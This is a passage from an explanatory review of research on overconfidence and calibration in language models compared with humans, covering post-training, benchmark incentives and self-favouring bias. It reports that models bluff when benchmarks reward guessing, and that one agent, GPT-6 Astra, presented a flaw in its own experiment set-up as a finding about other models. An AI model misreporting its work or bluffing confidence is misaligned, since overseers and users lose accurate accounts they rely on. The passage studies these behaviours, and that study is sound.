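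Compared with the control group, people who saw only the model's answer became 5.6 points more accurate, but their confidence rose even more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. People who also saw the model's confidence became about 7 points more accurate and 7.6 points more overconfident than the control group. By the end, they were 84.5% sure on average and right 69.9% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as o1 had been on these questions.

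Most of the harm came from answers in which the model was between 80% and 90% confident. Seeing these answers without the confidence figure raised people's overconfidence by about 13 points and did not make them more accurate. Answers above 90% raised accuracy by about 10 points and left overconfidence almost unchanged. A person who says "85%" is usually fairly sure, but the same figure from these models was a reason for caution, and participants had no way of knowing that. People who were unsure at the start were affected most, while those with above-median confidence barely changed.

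### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. Across all the sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. This nine-point overconfidence is close to the ten points Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people, although the questions were different.

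Results varied widely around the average, from overconfidence to underconfidence. On school-level science questions, where the models got between 91% and 98% right, ten of the 11 were underconfident. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was 86% confident but got 36% right. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 97% of the same puzzles right with an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. The two models erred in opposite directions because the puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3. The puzzle results come from only 86 questions, because the researchers dropped every question on which any model failed to give a usable reply.

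Science questions and logic puzzles differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A typical question asks for a guess at the age when an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening the margin makes a question easier without changing its subject or format.

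The test also let the researchers compare each stated probability directly with the true one, because US government life tables give the probability that a man of 25 will die between, say, 73 and 83. For most questions an answer is either right or wrong, so researchers need many answers to estimate how often a judge is right at a given level of confidence.

With a margin of one year, the hardest version, the models were 34.2% confident on average but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a margin of 20 years, the easiest version, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. This pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

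The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six that the study classes as chat models, which answer without reasoning at length first. Both groups guessed ages about equally well. The reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the chat models 52.8%, when the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. But the reasoning models were 53.5% confident on average and the chat models 66.5%. Their calibration errors were 3.7 and 15.0 points respectively.

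Michael and colleagues also calculated how much overconfidence grew with each point of difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, had a coefficient of 0.996. Its confidence was about 80% both on questions it had almost no chance of answering correctly and on questions it was almost certain to answer correctly.

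Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. When the researchers had another model check the written reasoning, it found strong signs of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their coefficients were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The division between reasoning and chat models is also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.19 and solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while the other chat models solved 29% to 38%.

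LifeEval had no human participants, so comparing models with people requires other experiments. Xu, Wen and colleagues compared three models with the students in Moore and Healy's quiz study in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025). The original quizzes were no longer available, so the models answered science questions at high-school, college and expert level instead. Their confidence changed less with difficulty than the students' estimates had. When Meta's Llama 3 70B gave its answer and its confidence together, its calibration error was 2 points on high-school biology, where it got 90% right, and 51 points on expert chemistry, where it got 31% right.

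GPT-4o behaved much the same on questions without answer options. On 100 fairly easy factual questions, it was 77% confident and got 74% right. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short but obscure factual questions, it was 87% confident and got 31% right.

### Why the hard-easy effect says little about causes

Almost any judge who is imprecise about difficulty will show the hard-easy effect, so finding it in both people and models doesn't mean that their overconfidence has the same cause. Michael and colleagues favour imprecision as the explanation of the effect, and psychologists had already proposed it for people.

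Suppose that a judge's confidence follows accuracy only halfway, with everything in percentage points:

$$\text{confidence} = 75 + 0.5\,(\text{accuracy} - 70)$$

On questions that the judge gets right 50% of the time, the judge's confidence is 65%, which is 15 points too high. At 70% accuracy, confidence is 75%, or 5 points too high. At 90% accuracy, it is 85%, or 5 points too low. The judge is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is enough to produce this pattern.

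Adjusting confidence too little as accuracy changes can be reasonable, as Moore and Healy's formula for quiz scores showed. Separately, the 75 in the equation makes the judge 5 points overconfident on questions of average difficulty. Replacing it with 70 would remove that excess, but the judge would still be 10 points overconfident at 50% accuracy and 10 points underconfident at 90%.

On LifeEval's measure, this judge has a coefficient of 0.5, between those of the reasoning models and the chat models. A rough version of the same calculation for people, using the average scores and guesses of Moore and Healy's students on easy and hard quizzes, gives about 0.12. The comparison is loose, because estimating a total score after taking a quiz is a different task from predicting an age at death. But it suggests that the students' confidence followed difficulty about as well as the reasoning models'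 did, and far better than the chat models'.

Researchers can also create a hard-easy effect by how they sort the questions. If they label questions "hard" because the judge happened to get them wrong, confidence on those questions will look too high even when it was reasonable beforehand. LifeEval avoids this problem by using life tables to determine difficulty.

The hard-easy effect is evidence that models and people show the same pattern, but only weak evidence that the pattern has the same cause in both. People's confidence may be imprecise because their memories are, and a model's may be imprecise because it tends to write the same few numbers. Either kind of imprecision would produce the effect. In LifeEval, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

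The slopes that Sun and colleagues found give reason to suspect that the hard-easy effect has different causes in people and in GPT-4o. A judge who sensibly kept their confidence close to the average would still be calibrated at each level of confidence, with a slope of 1, and would show the effect only when someone else sorted the questions by difficulty. People's slope of 0.5 and GPT-4o's slope of 2.57 fall on opposite sides of 1. A single explanation would have to account for both people's confidence being too spread out and GPT-4o's being too bunched together.

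### Do people and models revise their estimates after a task?

Besides rating their confidence in a single answer, people and models can predict their total score before a task and estimate it again afterwards, which shows whether they learned anything about their own performance by doing the task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies between late 2023 and early 2025.

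The first two studies asked for forecasts, and neither people nor models were consistently better calibrated. On American football games, people picked 60.6% of the winners and estimated that they had picked 58.7%, while ChatGPT picked 66.4% and estimated 67.1%. Google's Bard was overconfident by about nine percentage points, but it made only one set of forecasts a week for ten weeks. On the Oscars, people overestimated their score by 0.64 out of nine, while Gemini's average estimate was exactly right.

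The other three studies asked for estimates both before and after the task. In one, participants guessed what rough sketches depicted. In another, they answered trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given figure. The last asked about an unnamed American university, using data that nobody could look up. The table shows average scores and estimates:

| Task | Judge | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
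|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
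| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, Bittel quotes Cash describing a typical person who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15, and afterwards guesses 16. According to Cash, the models did not adjust in this way and, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. The most striking example is Gemini, which recognised fewer than one in 20 sketches and then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14.

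The full results are more mixed. On the trivia questions, people's first estimate of their score was almost exactly right, but they then lowered it to 9.7 out of 22, below the 11 they could expect from tossing coins. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates moved towards its true score in both of its tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's did in its only task.

On average, people lowered their estimates in all three tasks and Haiku lowered its estimates in both of its tasks, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet always raised theirs. A fixed tendency to revise up or down would explain much of the table, even if no judge learned anything, because lowering an estimate makes it more accurate if it started too high and less accurate if it started about right.

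The average distance between a person's estimate and their own score is better evidence that people learned something from the sketches. It fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches. Shifting every estimate by 0.2 sketches could not have reduced the distance by that much, so people must have adjusted to how well they had done individually. ChatGPT's average distance rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience. This is plausible for the sketches, but it doesn't explain why people failed to improve on the trivia questions.

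Whether people and models were overconfident about the same items depended on the task. Across the sketches, people's overconfidence and ChatGPT's had a correlation of 0.91. Across the trivia questions, the correlation between people's overconfidence and that of any of the four models was at most 0.11. People's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing their correct trivia answers from their incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

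### Personas and overplacement

Overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others, is harder to test in a model because it isn't obvious who the others are. Xu and colleagues asked each model to answer questions and estimate its score, first as itself and then in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

All three models estimated higher scores for themselves when playing experts and lower scores when playing laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Suppose a model gets five questions right in either role, but estimates six as itself and eight as an expert. It overestimates by one as itself and by three as an expert. Xu and colleagues subtract the first error from the second and call a positive result overplacement.

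A positive score here means that the model stated higher confidence when answering in the role than when answering as itself, which is not what Moore and Healy meant by the word. The same model answers both times, so there is no second test-taker. The experiment shows that naming a role in the prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its ability. This method does not test whether models overrate themselves relative to other models or to people.

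Demographic roles had a similar effect in two of the three models. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were less confident when the prompt cast them as women than when it cast them as men, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same in both roles. A developer who tells a model it is an expert may therefore get answers that are more confident but no more accurate.

### Models of 2026

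The best models tested in 2026 are close to calibrated or underconfident on easy questions, but they can still be 15 points or more too confident on difficult tasks with many steps. The 2026 studies provide less evidence about how these models compare with people, because they included only one human judge in total.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic and questions about particular words in well-known books. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

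The volunteer had the lowest calibration error, at 5.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error of 6.7 points at its standard setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 6.9 points and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model released at about the same time as the leaders, had the highest error, at 34 points.

The study ranks the models by a different measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, slightly better than the volunteer's 0.105 (lower is better). But the Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, and both models got more questions right than the volunteer, so their small lead is not evidence that they were better at judging their own answers.

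A broader test found less improvement. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rate themselves after each of 38 kinds of task. The models were persistently too optimistic in their confidence ratings, but less so in their ratings of how much effort a task had taken, which often predicted failure better. The ratings were on a scale from 1 to 10, which the researchers had to convert into probabilities, so the models' level of overconfidence can't be compared with the human figures.

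The contrast between easy and hard tasks is clearest in the leading models of September 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) first gave six of them a short quiz on reading charts. Anthropic's Fable 5 got 97% right but was 89% confident, and models from Alibaba, Meta and xAI were also underconfident, by 1.5 to 6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% right and was 98% confident. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident but got only 84% right.

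Sánchez then gave the models a harder task, which was to search a folder of financial documents and combine what they found. GPT-5.6 Sol was still about 98% confident but got about 82% of the questions right. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups and two thirds of those that needed five. If its confidence stayed near 98% throughout, it was almost perfectly calibrated on the easiest questions and about 30 points overconfident on the hardest.

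The models' overall overconfidence gap of 16 points is larger than the ten points Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people, but nobody has tested people on searching these documents, and they might do worse. The task also had only 41 questions, and a check of the automatic grader showed that some of the study's conclusions depended on how it marked the answers. Several of these models now have newer versions.

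A model's average overconfidence can also look acceptable when its confidence in individual answers doesn't help the user judge which are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a confidence figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. This was a single unusual task, and people's confidence was no more informative on the trivia questions used by Cash and colleagues.

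Most of these measurements are in English and may not hold in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 56 points, close to the overconfidence of GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The probabilities that the models computed for their answers had an error of 43 points, which is better but still poor. In English, stated confidence and computed probabilities were about equally well calibrated.

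## Why are language models overconfident?

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, probably causes much of the overconfidence. The probabilities a pretrained model assigns to its answers are close to calibrated, and post-training pushes them towards certainty. But pretrained models are already bad at stating their confidence as a percentage, so post-training can't be the only cause. Models also become more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own.

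### Why pretraining rewards calibrated probabilities

During pretraining, the model receives a penalty at every word, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of question the training text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$ and "no" the rest, its average penalty is:

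$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is exactly 0.7. It rises to 0.93 if the model exaggerates with $q$ at 0.95, because each "no" then carries a large penalty, and to 0.69 if the model hedges with $q$ at 0.5.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole responses. For example, the responses to which a model assigns more than a certain probability might make up 60% of its output but only 50% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the penalty, so training should remove the mismatch. The argument covers only one threshold, so its conclusion is weaker than calibration at every level of confidence.

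A model with calibrated probabilities still makes mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. The spread suggests that no single date had a high probability, yet each reply gave a date without expressing any doubt.

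Pretraining also scores a model on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If most web pages repeat a myth, a model that predicts them perfectly will give the myth a high probability.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported the same of the pretrained version of GPT-4, but found that the model was clearly less well calibrated on these questions after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring replies more likely.

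Such comparisons usually changed two things at once, because researchers tested the finished assistants in a chat format, with markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took six models from Meta, Alibaba and Google whose pretrained and post-trained versions are both public, and gave the post-trained versions the same multiple-choice questions as plain text and as a chat. The table shows the average calibration error of the six models, in percentage points:

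| Measure of confidence | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed probability of the answer letter | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Computed probability that a given answer is "true" | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| Stated confidence as a percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |

For the lower three rows, the researchers asked in turn about each of the four options, three of which were wrong, so those figures are not directly comparable with the top row. In the top row, post-training added 13 points of error and the chat format added about 3. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same two steps.

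The increase in calibration error depended heavily on the model. Post-training alone added about 2 points to the error of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 32 points to that of Google's Gemma 3 4B. In the chat format, Gemma got 58% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 42 points, about the same as if it had given every answer with 100% confidence.

Human ratings are one likely reason. People can't rate every reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and then adjust the assistant to score well with it. If raters like replies that sound sure, and can't always check them, the reward model will learn to score replies higher for sounding sure. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often gave higher scores to high-confidence replies whether or not they were correct.

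A second mechanism doesn't depend on tone at all. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and earns a point whenever it matches a rater, its average reward is:

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This keeps growing until $q$ reaches 1, so the best policy is to give A every time. The pretraining penalty, by contrast, was lowest at $q = 0.7$. Developers usually limit how much such training can change a model, which weakens the effect. Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the loss of alternative answers "preference collapse" and blame it for miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also describe this work.

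Post-training seems to distort a model's information about its own accuracy more than destroy it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) divided the scores behind Gemma 3 12B's probabilities by 3.3 before an experiment. With two options, this turns a raw probability of 99% into 80%. After the correction, calibration error was 9 points and the AUROC was 0.88, so the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well.

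These comparisons still don't show which part of post-training is responsible. Post-training uses example replies and machine-written text as well as ratings, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that singled out instruction examples and synthetic data. More post-training also doesn't always mean more overconfidence, since reasoning models get a great deal of it and were much better calibrated than the chat models on LifeEval.

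People may overrate themselves because they want to feel competent or impress others. This is the closest human parallel to overconfidence learned from a reward model, but an assistant could learn it without having either wish, because the preference for confidence would come from the raters.

Pretrained models are also evidence against another explanation psychologists give for human overconfidence, unknown unknowns. A person can be too sure because she has never thought of the fact that would change her mind, and Sun and colleagues suggested that models similarly cannot detect what their training data left out. But a pretrained model has much the same gaps in its knowledge as the assistant made from it, and its probabilities are close to calibrated, so gaps alone can't explain the assistant's miscalibration. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer.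 Unknown unknowns could matter more on open questions, where the model may never consider the right answer.

### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost a point, the guess would be worth

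$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.5$$

and "I don't know" would be the better reply.

They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right is then worth:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, and a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores −2 on average. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, and the same guess scores −6.5.

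A benchmark that doesn't penalise wrong answers can rank the less honest of two equally knowledgeable models higher. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One says it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten more right, and scores 70 despite 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

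This explains well why models answer questions they should decline, but it explains overconfidence less well. The tests don't score stated confidence, so a test-taker with a 25% chance of being right gains nothing by claiming 95% instead of 25%. The evidence is also limited to an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to see whether their confidence changed.

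Students bluff in exams for the same reason, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while models are always being tested. But bluffing differs from overconfidence, because a student who bluffs knows that the answer is a guess. The human participants of Sun and colleagues were still slightly overconfident even though they were paid most for reporting their confidence honestly, so something other than a reward for bluffing must have caused their overconfidence.

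### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model's earlier answer stays in its context, which raises the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. They left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half, which can't be done with people because they remember what they have just said.

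Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 85% of hidden answers and 39% of visible ones. When the prompt gave no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer was about 21 points too high. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept a visible answer more often than a hidden one.

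Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- To see whether the model was just copying, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number of two, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own visible answers 8.8% of the time, so it was still reading the question.
- They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, in case text in the context simply outweighs knowledge from training. The effect was about as large as before.
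- They told the model that the first answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, with changes of mind at 33% when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

The last result is the strongest evidence that ownership matters, because the answer stayed in view and only its supposed source changed.

The same model also lost too much confidence when someone disagreed. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or about 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule allows, which in this example would take it to about 37%. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. A general habit of sounding sure can't explain why the model became underconfident when someone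 disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made it too deferential, but simple flattery should have made it overreact to agreement as well.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested ownership more directly by putting the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asking the model how likely it was to be right. On average, the six models were 18 percentage points more confident in the assistant's version when they answered in percentages, and 27 points more confident when they chose from the scale of words. On that scale, the gap ranged from 2.5 to 46 points across models. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" comes from the 27-point average. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, showed the same effect, at 11 points in percentages and 22 in words.

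Only one of the four options could be right, so the models' confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the assistant's answers, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, the totals ranged from 135% to 243%. The models were overconfident in both cases, so presenting answers as the assistant's own increases overconfidence but isn't its only cause.

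Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the models treat having given an answer as evidence that it was a good one. That would be a fair inference if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers inserted each option as the model's answer. Some of the effect may also come from a slight difference in wording, since one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

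Models also tend to prefer their own work to others' when judging both. A study of hiring, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), found that models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones of equal quality, with a bias of 68% to 88%. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it stronger.

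A model might favour its own writing because it gives that kind of phrasing high probability, even with no label saying who wrote it. This preference is not quite the same as overconfidence. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case closer to overconfidence, in which the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its staff's work. GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models rather than as a flaw in its own set-up.

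People show a similar choice-supportive bias. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite, participants first chose between two possible directions for a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the choice they had just made. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that people and models share a basic strategy of favouring consistency over accuracy. The experiments show the same error in both and suggest that it depends on the choice being one's own, but they are less convincing evidence of a shared cause. Explanations for the bias in people include avoiding regret, saving mental effort, and remembering a chosen option as better than it was. Faulty memory can't explain the bias in Gemma, which had its exact answer in view, and nobody tested it for anything like regret.

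### Copying how people state confidence

A model may write "95%" because people usually write that number in similar sentences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit this idea to Xiong and colleagues (2024), who suggested that models imitate how people express uncertainty. The chat models in LifeEval tend to answer in multiples of 5%, which fits this idea, and Xu and colleagues note that stated confidence usually falls between 80% and 100%.

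The best evidence for imitation is in the first column of the table above. The probabilities that pretrained models assigned to their answers had a calibration error of only 6 points, but the percentages they stated had an error of 39 points. Human ratings can't explain that gap, because these models had not yet been trained on any. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the number a writer would put down, which doesn't depend on whether the model is right. However, pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so some of their percentages may be close to random.

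Rounding a probability to the nearest 5% does almost no harm, because it changes the number by at most 2.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Rounding also doesn't explain why models choose 90% and 95% so often, since 55% and 60% are just as round. Plain imitation of people doesn't explain it either, since the people in the study by Sun and colleagues were far less confident than GPT-4o. Perhaps people mostly write down how sure they are when they are very sure, but that is a guess.

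People may already have misjudged how likely they are to be right before they round their confidence. Once they settle on an answer, they tend to remember the facts that support it, which is why listing reasons against their answers made Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants less overconfident. A model that only imitates the way people word their confidence can arrive at 95% without this selective memory.

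### What the remedies reveal about the causes

A successful remedy for overconfidence can be evidence of its cause only if the remedy does more than lower confidence, because making an overconfident judge less sure improves calibration whatever the cause.

Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions, asked how many it could get right, and collected its answers in a separate conversation. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asked for the answers and the estimate together. Separating the two cut the average calibration error across nine sets of science questions from 25 to 14 points for Llama 3 70B, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o.

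This fits the ownership explanation, because the model doesn't see an answer of its own. Xu and colleagues instead think that producing facts leaves the model less capacity to judge its confidence, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. For Llama and Claude, much of the gain also came from a general drop in confidence. On college biology, where both got about 90% right, the method raised their calibration errors from 5 and 8 points to 17. With accuracy that high, errors of this size must be mostly underconfidence. GPT-4o didn't have this problem, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely than before.

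Presenting the model's answer as the user's is a cleaner test of ownership, because almost everything else stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error by 18 points when models stated their confidence as percentages and by 26 when they used words, which made the assistants about as well calibrated as their pretrained versions. It also helped more than a uniform cut in confidence would, because the models' confidence in some wrong answers fell from as high as 60% to nearly zero.

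Another common remedy is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement between its answers as confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared this with asking for a confidence figure, using trivia questions and two families of models. Agreement was a poor substitute for the stated figure because the models often repeated the same mistake. Preference collapse would have this effect, since it concentrates a model's probability on one answer even when that answer is wrong.

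A more fundamental fix is to change the training rather than the prompt. Leng and colleagues corrected the reward models' bias toward confident answers, and Luo and colleagues (2025) used the calibrated pretrained model to correct the assistant made from it. Both methods are based on the view that post-training causes overconfidence, and the second can work only if the pretrained model's probabilities contain useful information about its accuracy.

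Developers can also make confidence part of the score, the direction suggested by the title of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). One simple version gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{reward} = y - (c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A model with a 25% chance of being right scores about 0.06 on average if it says 25%, and −0.43 if it says 95%. It still gains slightly by guessing, but it now scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. By contrast, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would stop the guess but give the model no reason to state an accurate percentage when it does answer.

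## Does too much information make language models worse?

Extra material usually makes language models less accurate, but how much depends on the material. Blank space and unrelated text reduce the strongest models' accuracy only slightly. Text that resembles the information needed for the task reduces it more, and scrambling the order of the facts can reduce it further still. There is little evidence so far that models show the human inverted U, in which adding relevant information first improves decisions and then worsens them.

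"Too much information" can mean a longer prompt, irrelevant text, text misleadingly similar to what the model needs, or more relevant evidence than the task requires. Most tests change several of these at once. A model that receives 50 documents instead of one has a longer prompt, more to ignore and more chances to confuse one document with another, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

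### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came close to isolating the effect of prompt length. They took short problems, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with up to 30,000 tokens (roughly 22,000 English words) of other material. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The problems were school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks, and a simple exercise of adding up three variables from a list of 50.

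The researchers made the filler less distracting in steps. They began with essays, then used blank spaces, and finally applied a mask that stopped the model from drawing on the filler at all. With the mask, the model works from exactly the same text as in the short version, but the question is further from the facts. Accuracy still fell in both of the small open models they tested this way:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
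|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

To test whether the models did worse because they couldn't find the facts in a long prompt, Du and colleagues asked them to copy the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama copied them perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as with the short prompts, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. The copying was a separate request, so although Llama could find the facts, it may not always have done so while solving the problems. The distance between the facts and the question doesn't fully explain the loss either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the researchers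 put the blank space first and kept the facts next to the question.

Scores fell much less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths. The figures for Anthropic's Claude are hard to rely on. They include a 68-point fall on multiple-choice questions, unlike any other result for the commercial models, and the row for adding variables is identical to the row for programming, which looks like a copying error.

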